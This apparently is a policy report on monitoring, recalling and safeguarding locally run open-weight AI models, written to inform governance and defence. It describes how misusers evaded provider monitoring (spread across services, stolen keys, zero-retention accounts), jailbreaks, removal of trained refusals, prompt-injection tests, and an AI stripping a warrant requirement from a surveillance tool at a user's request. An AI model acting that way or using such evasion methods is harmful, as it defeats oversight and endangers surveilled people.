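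Downloads come closer to measuring local use. CAISI counted Hugging Face downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters. A month after release, it had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's gpt-oss models had at the same age. The smaller gpt-oss model fits on a gaming graphics card, which may explain part of the difference.

A download count can still understate or overstate how widely a model is used. A company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand laptops, or download it again every time a cloud server restarts. Some people try a model for an evening and never open it again.

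## What monitoring is lost when a model runs locally, and what can replace it

The provider of a central AI service can know who sent each request, what it contained and what the same customer asked last week, and it uses this information to find and stop some misuse. When the model runs on the user's own hardware, the provider sees none of this. The operator of a download site knows that somebody fetched the model, and other observers can recover only parts of the missing information.

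### How a provider finds misuse

Monitoring starts with logs. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four count the tokens in each request and can trace requests to an account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain models, including Claude Mythos.

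Nobody could read all of this text, so automatic classifiers score requests and answers for signs of harm. A classifier can block a request at once or flag it for later inspection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request that a classifier blocked in May 2026. The user wanted help with a grant application that proposed engineering enhanced versions of the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The company does not claim that these scientists intended harm.

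A single request often looks harmless, so investigators also connect sessions and accounts. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets split its work across many sessions so that none revealed the purpose. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The sites shared web hosting, which let Anthropic trace them all to one operator's account.

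Two surveillance units in Iran used 16 Claude accounts between them, and both were building software for the same central database of suspects. Someone who examined a single computer in one unit might have found a browser extension that harvested identities, or an analysis of tweets, but probably not the connection between the units.

People then have to judge whether a pattern is misuse and who is behind it, often with evidence from outside the service. Anthropic began investigating a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic relies on public sources to follow a propaganda campaign's material after it leaves Claude.

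If investigators confirm the misuse, the provider can ban every account it has linked to the group and warn others. Anthropic passed findings to governments and rival AI developers, and in a case involving fake dating apps, it told Apple and Google who had published them. Bans do not always last; the people behind the scientists' platform regained access to Claude within days.

### A surveillance system in Mali

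A case in Mali shows that a provider can discover a lot about how its model is used but can do little about a local model. A Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude as the main engineer of a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's networks. It can recognize a voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes the dossiers.

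Anthropic could see all this because the consultant used Claude to write the software. It banned the account, which ended that help, but the finished system uses models that run on the intelligence service's own premises. The ban did not affect those models, and Anthropic cannot see whom they write dossiers about.

If the consultant had also used a local model for the programming, Anthropic would have had nothing to find, and people outside Mali might not know that the system exists. The consultant would have had to use a weaker model, but open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

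OpenAI learned about another group's local models almost by accident. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

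Other reports the user wanted edited described at least hundreds of staff and systematic use of AI, mostly open-weight models running locally. One mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and it would not have known about the use of these models if the user had not wanted help with the writing.

Providers' reports include local models only when the people running them also use a central service. The reports therefore can't show how much misuse is local, and they probably make local misuse look rarer than it is.

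Some people who could use a local model choose a central one. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts criticizing American data centres and technology policy. OpenAI could not say why they had not used Chinese models. Better quality may be one reason, though the difference is now small for some tasks. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the open-weight Kimi K3 was about as good as the best models at matching social media accounts that belonged to the same person, except in the hardest cases.

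### The limits of provider monitoring

Users can spread their work across several services. After Anthropic's bans, the developer of the scientists' platform rerouted its biology questions to other companies' more permissive models and wrote an automatic test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that more of the groups it stopped seemed to be using several models. A Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report used Claude and also ran another model on an internal network. Providers can warn one another, but none can ban a user from a rival's service or from a local model.

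The name on an account may also be wrong. One French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The hacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners.

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A second check of the flagged conversations that keeps 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the innocent ones would leave 81 dangerous and about 100 innocent, few enough for people to read. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes.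 If both react to the same words, many more innocent conversations would remain, including some like Hugging Face's refused attack logs.

When a classifier flags a conversation, a large provider can pay for a second check and a team of reviewers. On a laptop, the same classifier would raise about one false alarm in every thousand conversations, and there would usually be nobody trained to judge the alarms.

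Some customers also pay for less monitoring. According to Ansari, OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from its abuse logs or choose to have nothing retained. Companies with confidential data have good reason to want this, but it leaves investigators with no past conversations to examine. The scientists' platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users kept using Claude through such services after the bans.

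Finally, monitoring reduces users' privacy, including that of people who never chose the provider. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, of sending Claude almost 300,000 requests in ten days from customers who thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic's investigators could see some of what these people had written, including an engineer's internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. In another case, they linked nine accounts to a Russian team building attack drones and found that eight contained only ordinary freelance work.

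*Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) treats freedom from this kind of surveillance as one of the main benefits of local models, particularly for political activists. The dissidents whom the Chinese operation harassed might have good reason to want a model that no company or government can monitor.

The evidence on provider monitoring comes almost entirely from companies that sell central services. They choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't check their logs. Anthropic says its cases are not typical misuse. These cases are good evidence that monitoring can uncover large operations, but they don't show what share of misuse it catches.

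### What an employer can see

An employer that owns the computers can replace more of the provider's monitoring than anyone else can. The software that most large employers use to install updates can also list the programs on each laptop and search for model files, which are easy to notice because they take up many gigabytes. An employer can also put one approved model on a shared server and have staff connect to it under their own names. The server can then log every request and run a classifier on it, much as a provider would. If the model has to work on laptops away from the office, the program that runs it can store a log and send it to the employer later.

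The employer needs both the inventory and the log. The inventory shows that a model is present but not how anyone uses it, and the log records only activity in the program that writes it. An employee who can install a second program can avoid the log, so the employer also has to control who may install software.

Even a careful employer sees only its own staff's requests. If someone sends the same odd request from forty hospitals, a provider that serves them all may recognize a campaign, while each hospital sees only one of the requests. The hospitals could recover some of this ability by sharing descriptions of suspicious patterns without the patients' details. Security teams already share the addresses and file names that attackers use, and Anthropic's report includes lists of them.

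An employer's log also doesn't help when the employer is doing the harm. Mali's intelligence service, for example, could log every dossier its system writes, but it has no reason to report itself.

### What a cloud company can see

Many organizations rent the servers that large open-weight models need. *Position* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways the cloud company that owns the servers could look for misuse, and serious obstacles to each.

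A cloud company could check its customers' identities, as banks do. Critics have objected that this conflicts with privacy rules. An identity check also doesn't show what a customer does afterward.

A company that runs the model for its customers could monitor content by scanning their requests automatically and keeping only those that a very precise classifier flags, for example for work on dangerous pathogens. Monitoring is much harder when customers rent bare machines and run the model themselves. It might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer is processing it. Even then, Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or make commercial sense.

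The company could also monitor how much computing power a customer uses, without reading anything. This might reveal work that benefits from very long runs, such as searching software for security flaws, though Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether such runs would stand out from normal use. A single attack probably would not stand out, since each GLM-5.2 run in AISI's simulated network cost about $46, too little to notice in an ordinary company's cloud bill. An attacker who made thousands of attempts would be easier to spot.

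Ansari describes a more detailed signal, a record of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active for each request. It could help distinguish programming from, say, recalling facts. None of the four companies in Ansari's survey makes such records available. The records would also be of limited use against hackers, because defenders and attackers both write programs.

Goemans and colleagues think these methods would work best together. A flag from a classifier, together with a sudden burst of computing, could justify inspecting a few specific logs, unless the company has verified that the customer does this kind of work legitimately. As in the false-alarm example, requiring a second signal would rule out most innocent cases.

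None of these methods covers hardware that the user owns. A government that runs its own data centre is both the cloud company and the customer. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of AI models, and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself.

### Internet scans and download sites

Researchers can find some local models by scanning the internet. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Owners sometimes open it to a network so that colleagues or other devices can use it, and a mistake in the settings can open it to everyone. A scanning program sends a short request to millions of internet addresses on Ollama's usual port and records which answer with a list of their models. Repeating the scan shows which servers stay online.

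A scan can show which models are popular on exposed servers and roughly where those servers are, but not what people ask them. The number of addresses is a poor guide to the number of users. One server may serve a whole department, the scan may count a server twice if its address changes, and some servers are decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers.

A bigger problem is that scans miss most local models, because home routers and office firewalls usually block incoming connections. The servers that respond belong mainly to careless owners, so scans are more useful for warning these owners than for measuring local use. A stranger who finds an open server can run requests on it for free, and any harm will seem to come from the owner's address.

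Besides counting downloads, companies that host open-weight models can monitor some of the changes people make to them. People often publish their modified versions on a site such as Hugging Face, which can review the changes and remove the worst models. Sokhansanj recounts how Hugging Face took down a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the website 4chan, though the model remained available elsewhere. Hosts cannot detect changes that people make to a downloaded model and never publish.

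### Sokhansanj's proposals for local AI

Sokhansanj argues that governments could watch local models directly only by monitoring people's personal computers, which would be impractical and violate their rights. The paper instead proposes three technical measures that rely mostly on cooperation.

Provenance marks are labels or hidden signals that show where content came from and whether AI made it. Sokhansanj proposes that open-source communities agree on voluntary standards for these marks and enforce them through reputation and peer review, while professions such as journalism could develop their own. A news photographer who wants readers' trust has a good reason to follow such standards, but a propagandist doesn't. AI tools can also remove watermarks, even those designed to be hard to erase. Sokhansanj also recommends free tools for detecting unlabelled AI content, which don't need the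 creator's cooperation but can only identify content as likely to come from AI.

An "ethical runtime environment" is a layer of software around a local model that enforces limits chosen by the user. A therapist could block answers that might harm vulnerable patients, and a researcher working on a sensitive subject could keep a log. The software could also check whether anyone has tampered with the model, and pause it when it crosses a limit until the user allows it to continue. Because users can change the limits or turn them off, the software protects them from accidents and sabotaged models but does not protect other people from the users. It would be stronger on an employer's laptops if the employer set the limits and staff could not change them, but then it would no longer be the voluntary tool Sokhansanj has in mind.

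The third proposal is to monitor open-source AI projects, whose code, training data, error reports and requests for new features are often public. Sokhansanj cites researchers who built a system to look for signs of ethical violations in such records on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An early warning might be a project starting to collect data for making fake videos of real people. Unlike the marks and the runtime software, this monitoring can work without the developers' consent, but only while they work in public. Sokhansanj wants developers and users to run the monitoring themselves, because they might see outside control as an abuse of their openness.

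All three could reduce accidents and careless harm, which may be most of the harm local models cause, but they would have done little about the system in Mali.

### Watching for the harm itself

Some observers can notice misuse without knowing which model was involved or where it ran. As far as OpenAI could tell, ChatGPT was not used to carry out the campaign against Takaichi. But social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, according to the user's own report. OpenAI found more of the campaign by searching for a hashtag that the report mentioned. Hardly anyone had responded to the posts.

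This kind of monitoring usually comes later than a provider's, which can catch a campaign while its organizers are still planning it. It also works only if the harm passes through something that others monitor. Social media companies look for fake accounts and banks look for fraud, but a person whose calls the Malian system records may never notice.

The table lists who can still see something, and how a determined user avoids each of them.

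| Layer | What it can see | Whom it covers | How a determined user falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a central service | Requests, answers and patterns across accounts | Its own customers | Uses a local model or another provider |
| Employer | Models on its devices and requests to approved models | Its staff, on devices it manages | Uses a personal device |
| Cloud company | Customers' identities and use of computing power; sometimes content | People who rent its machines | Owns the hardware |
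| Internet scan | Which models an exposed server offers | Owners who leave a server open | Keeps the server private |
| Download site | Downloads and published modifications | People who use the site | Gets a copy elsewhere and modifies it privately |
| Monitoring of open projects | Public code, data and discussions | Developers who work in public | Works in private |
| Provenance marks | Whether AI made a piece of content | Creators who choose to use them | Leaves out or removes the mark |
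| Runtime software with limits set by the user | Whatever the user decides to log | Willing users | Turns it off |
| Social media companies, banks and other possible targets | Posts, payments or attacks that reach them | Anyone whose actions pass through their systems | Causes harm that they are not in a position to notice |

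## Responding to an incident when copies cannot be called back

Once someone notices misuse or a fault in a model, responders have to learn what is wrong, contain the harm, correct the model, recall it if a correction would take too long, and report the incident to the authorities. A company that runs a central service can do all of this itself. With local copies, most of this work falls to the owners, and some of them will never hear about the problem or won't want it fixed.

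In June 2026 the US government used export controls for the first time to make a company withdraw a commercial AI model. Four days later a Chinese developer published the weights of another model, so no government could withdraw it.

### Learning of a fault and containing it

A provider learns of many faults from its own records and of others from outsiders. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it began keeping all traffic to them for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so it could study attacks that work across many requests. After the June incident, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit ways around Fable 5's safeguards and said it would set up a team to watch for such reports around the clock.

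The developer of an open-weight model has no such records from local copies, so it has to wait for an owner or researcher to report a problem. These reports may be better, though, because researchers can test their own copies for as long as they like without permission.

A provider can often contain a fault without stopping the service. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and send them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If Anthropic discovers a new danger, it can send more kinds of request to the older model without interrupting other users.

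The owner of a local copy can act as quickly as a central provider, but only on that copy. A hospital whose model misreads drug doses can withdraw it within minutes. Other hospitals with the same weights will keep using the model until someone warns them, and the developer usually doesn't know who they are.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organizations that defend important software.

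On Thursday night Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

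At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a written order from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

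The letter did not explain the security concern. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case, as reported in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model.

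Anthropic disputed this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The statement describes the jailbreak as narrow, essentially a request to read some code and fix the flaws, and says it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models on these grounds would halt almost every new release. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

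Anthropic later tested whether other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all could. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

These are the company's own tests, and the government has not published its evidence. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. The outcome of the dispute also fits Anthropic's account better than Sacks's, because the main technical change was one new filter. But Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, which may have helped settle the dispute.

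On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because the government could approve each organization that received it. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1, after about 18 days offline.

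Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic could install it for every user at once, without changing the model's weights or asking customers to do anything. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a similar filter, but each owner of a copy would have to choose to run it.

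### What the shutdown cost other people

The shutdown affected every customer, although the jailbreak came from researchers at one company. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes one customer, Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. Legion is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. It sued the US government on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

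Legion argued that it could not win back the competitive ground it lost while cut off from the best models. That is hard to accept in full, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Opus 4.8 was still available. A recall would do much more damage if it removed a model that businesses had built into their products over a year or two.

The order also cut off AISI's access to the models while it was evaluating them. A recall can therefore interrupt efforts to find out what is wrong. Rozenshtein makes a similar point about Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Researchers with their own copy of the weights would not have lost access.

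Customers who could switch to another model still had work to do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to find every internal tool that might call the suspended models, including tools that adopt the newest model automatically. They also had to check whether their own policies and promises to clients allowed the replacement. A company that keeps a list of these tools and has already tested a substitute could do this in hours.

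The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called the order an effective advertisement for other countries to develop their own AI. This seems right, because foreign hospitals and ministries learned that they could lose an American model on a Friday evening over a dispute they had no part in, and a local model is one of the few protections against that.

### The legal questions

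The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never applied one to every foreigner in the world.

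Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China. The letter did not explain how the models served military intelligence, or why the ban also covered people from all other countries.

The larger doubt is whether using a model over a network involves an export at all. Under the department's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights. The department has previously said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its best reply is probably that access allows distillation,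 in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If distillation can copy the model's abilities, access could amount to a slow release.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's authority plausible but noted that export controls had not traditionally covered the remote use of American software. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not clearly apply already. The controls fit the weights themselves much better, but in a central service the weights never leave the provider's machines.

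No court settled any of this. Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not needed review by other departments. He added that AI companies now know his office has tools to limit the spread of their models. Anyone who depends on an American central service should assume the government could do this again.

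### The release of GLM-5.2 in the same week

Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available to its paying subscribers on June 13, the day after the Commerce Department's order, and some accounts give that as the release date. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) dates the release of the weights to June 16, and NVIDIA (2026) gives the same date for their appearance on Hugging Face. The later date matters for a recall because until then Z.ai could have withdrawn the model by switching off its own service.

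The opportunity to recall the model disappeared quickly. The licence allows almost any use, and by June 17 Willison could choose from nine companies already running the model for customers. A government that wanted to recall it would have had to reach all nine, wherever they operated, and everyone who had downloaded the weights.

GLM-5.2 was less dangerous than Fable 5 without its safeguards, so the suspension did keep people from using a stronger model for 18 days, whether or not that was necessary. But roughly five months after the government's recall order, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Anyone with enough hardware could then run a model with similar hacking ability that nobody else could switch off.

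### How a correction spreads among local copies

When the developer of an open-weight model publishes a corrected version, some owners install it in the first week, some take months and some never do. If $n$ is the share of copies that never update, and half of the others update every $h$ days, then the share still faulty after $t$ days is

$$F(t) = n + (1 - n)\,2^{-t/h}$$

Suppose that 20% of copies never update and the rest update with a half-life of 14 days. After 30 days, a little over two half-lives, about 23% of the copies that will eventually update have not yet done so. These make up about 18% of all copies. Together with the 20% that never update, about 38% of all copies have not been updated.

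| Half-life | Never update | Still faulty after 30 days | Still faulty after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 20% | 38% | 21% |
| 7 days | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| 14 days | 10% | 30% | 11% |

Getting willing owners to update twice as fast helps most in the first month. By the third month, almost all of the remaining faulty copies belong to people who will never update, so only reaching them makes a difference. A central service doesn't have this problem because its users don't hold copies that need updating.

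No one appears to have published comparable figures for model weights, but there are some for Ollama, a popular program for running them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet every day for a year and found 152,137 addresses where an Ollama server was open to anyone. For each of five known security flaws, they found that only 0.43% to 2.90% of the servers running a version older than the fix upgraded at the same address.

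Taken literally, this would put $n$ at 97% or more, which is surely too high. Half of the addresses were visible on no more than five days, so many servers disappeared from view before their owners had much time to update. A server that moved to a new address and then upgraded would not count as upgraded. Exposed servers also belong largely to careless owners. But even if the true upgrade rate were ten times higher, most of these servers would keep their flaws.

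The software in use improved over the year, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones started with newer versions. Model weights may not improve in the same way, since someone who sets up a new server can copy an old model onto it.

Replacing weights also takes more effort than updating a program. The full version of GLM-5.2 is 1.51 terabytes, which takes about 34 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. An owner who has compressed the model or trained it further on company documents has to repeat that work on the new version and test the result. Some owners will reasonably decide that fixing a minor fault isn't worth the effort.

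Whether owners install a correction depends on the kind of fault. If a model gets drug doses wrong, the fault harms its owner, who will want the correction. If a model helps people break into computers, those who use it for that have good reason to keep the old version. Nearly all of them might never update, even if nearly everyone else installs the correction within a week. A developer could prevent this only if each copy needed a permission that expires, and the owner of a published open-weight model can remove any such requirement.

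### What incident-reporting laws ask

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

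The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to the weights without authorization, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that the model contributes in certain ways to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident
- someone loses control of the model and this causes death or injury
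- outside a test, the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first and last barely apply to an open-weight model on someone else's computer. Its licence usually lets anyone change the weights, so a change is not unauthorized, and the developer does no monitoring there that the model could evade. The other two could happen with a local copy, but the developer would probably learn of them from the news.

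SB 53 does not require a developer to report an incident it can't see, because the deadline runs from discovery. The law also does not require a report from a hospital or company that only runs the model. Members of the public may report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services does not have to review their reports. The thresholds for required reports are also high. SB 53 would probably not have required a report about the Fable 5 jailbreak, which led to the June recall, because nobody has described any injury or damage from it.

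New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter limit of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, even if they publish the weights. Keeping track seems to include some duty to look for incidents, perhaps by following security news and giving owners an address to write to, but it does not let the developer see what happens on the owners' machines.

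Lawmakers could fill part of this gap by requiring large organizations to report serious incidents with the models they run. European banks already have to report major technology incidents under DORA, whoever supplied the technology. Such a requirement would produce reports from hospitals and companies that want to obey the law, but not from criminals or Mali's intelligence service.

### What a developer or government can still do

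The most obvious step is to publish an advisory that describes the fault and how to correct it. A provider of a central service can correct a fault before announcing it, but the developer of an open-weight model has to announce it so that owners know to update, and attackers read the same advisory. With the figures above, 38% of copies would still have the fault a month later.

An advisory does more good if it reaches owners directly. Xu and colleagues found that the five networks with the most exposed Ollama servers all belonged to cloud or hosting companies, which can contact their customers. The researchers also recommend safer default settings. Ollama's official package for Docker, a common way of installing server software, accepts connections from any network when installed with the standard instructions. Because new servers replace old ones so quickly, a safer default could spread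 faster than a patch that owners have to install.

A download site can remove a faulty or dangerous model, and a government can ask cloud companies to stop running it. These steps reduce the number of new copies and keep the model from casual users. They don't affect copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can upload the weights elsewhere, as happened with the model that Hugging Face removed.

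Defending the likely targets works even if every attacker keeps a copy. Anthropic gave the first model of this class to a limited group of defenders in April so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before others did. By early June about 200 firms had access, according to Wingrove and Metz. An open-weight model of similar hacking ability became available in November, so the first defenders had a head start of about seven months. The flaws they fixed in that time are less useful to an attacker with a local model, provided that the people who run the affected software have installed the fixes.

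## Preventing misuse when the user holds the weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that wants to prevent their misuse has to act before release. Most safeguards around a central service run on the developer's machines and have no effect on a copy running elsewhere. The rest are built into the weights, and their value depends on how hard they are to remove.

### Which safeguards survive release

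A central provider can control who uses its model. It may check customers' identities and keep its most capable or least restricted models for people it has vetted, an arrangement called tiered access. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Anyone can download published weights without registering.

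The provider can also run classifiers on requests and answers, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) points out that a downloaded model has no such filters and that nobody can revoke access to it. A hospital can install its own classifier, but this doesn't prevent misuse by criminals, who won't install one.

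A model learns to refuse harmful requests in training, so this behavior is part of the weights and comes with every download. However, anyone who holds the weights can remove it.

Finally, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. This safeguard is the hardest to undo after release, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of just bypassing its refusals.

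| Safeguard | Central service | Local copy with a careful owner | Local copy with a determined attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and tiered access | Works, except against false or stolen accounts | The owner can control its own staff's access | Gone |
| Classifiers and account bans | Work, with some errors | Work if the owner sets them up | Gone |
| Trained refusals | Work, usually with classifiers as a second check | Work as well as they did at release | Removable |
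| Knowledge left out of training | Works | Works | Partly works, until the attacker supplies the knowledge |

Some safeguards protect the owner, who has no reason to remove them. One example is resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, although attacks that an automated system kept refining succeeded sooner against it than against closed US models. A bank running a local model can rely on this kind of protection much more than the public can rely on the model's refusals.

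### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 hacking requests that each clearly stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. The model refused most of them, both without a jailbreak and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak often made the answers less detailed.

But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to do the work without saying that it was for an attack. CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which could run to 300 turns, that required it to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model's refusals therefore depended largely on attackers saying that they planned an attack.

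It is hard to see how training alone could make a model refuse to write exploits for attackers while still writing them for defenders. Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious, and their requests look much the same. A central provider can get around this problem by finding out who is asking, but the weights contain no information about who is using them.

GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. This test measured whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether its answers were correct.

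CAISI left the trained refusals in place throughout, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to Project Glasswing's defenders because the model could build complete exploits by itself. By late September, researchers at Anthropic had concluded that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was nearly as good.

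Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test of 100 tasks that required taking full control of an open-source program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero.

These differences are too small to show which model is better, since chance could easily account for a gap of six exploits in 410 attempts or two tasks in a hundred. More importantly, GLM-5.3 could do something that its predecessor, released only two months earlier, could not do at all.

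One of the researchers also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

GLM-5.3 refuses if someone openly asks it to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Vonk, though, two of the three techniques are impossible on Claude because Anthropic keeps the weights and restricts what customers can send. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of running a model centrally more than any advantage in Claude's training. If somebody stole Claude's weights, its refusals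 might be just as easy to remove.

Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Other people put altered versions online within days of GLM-5.3's release.

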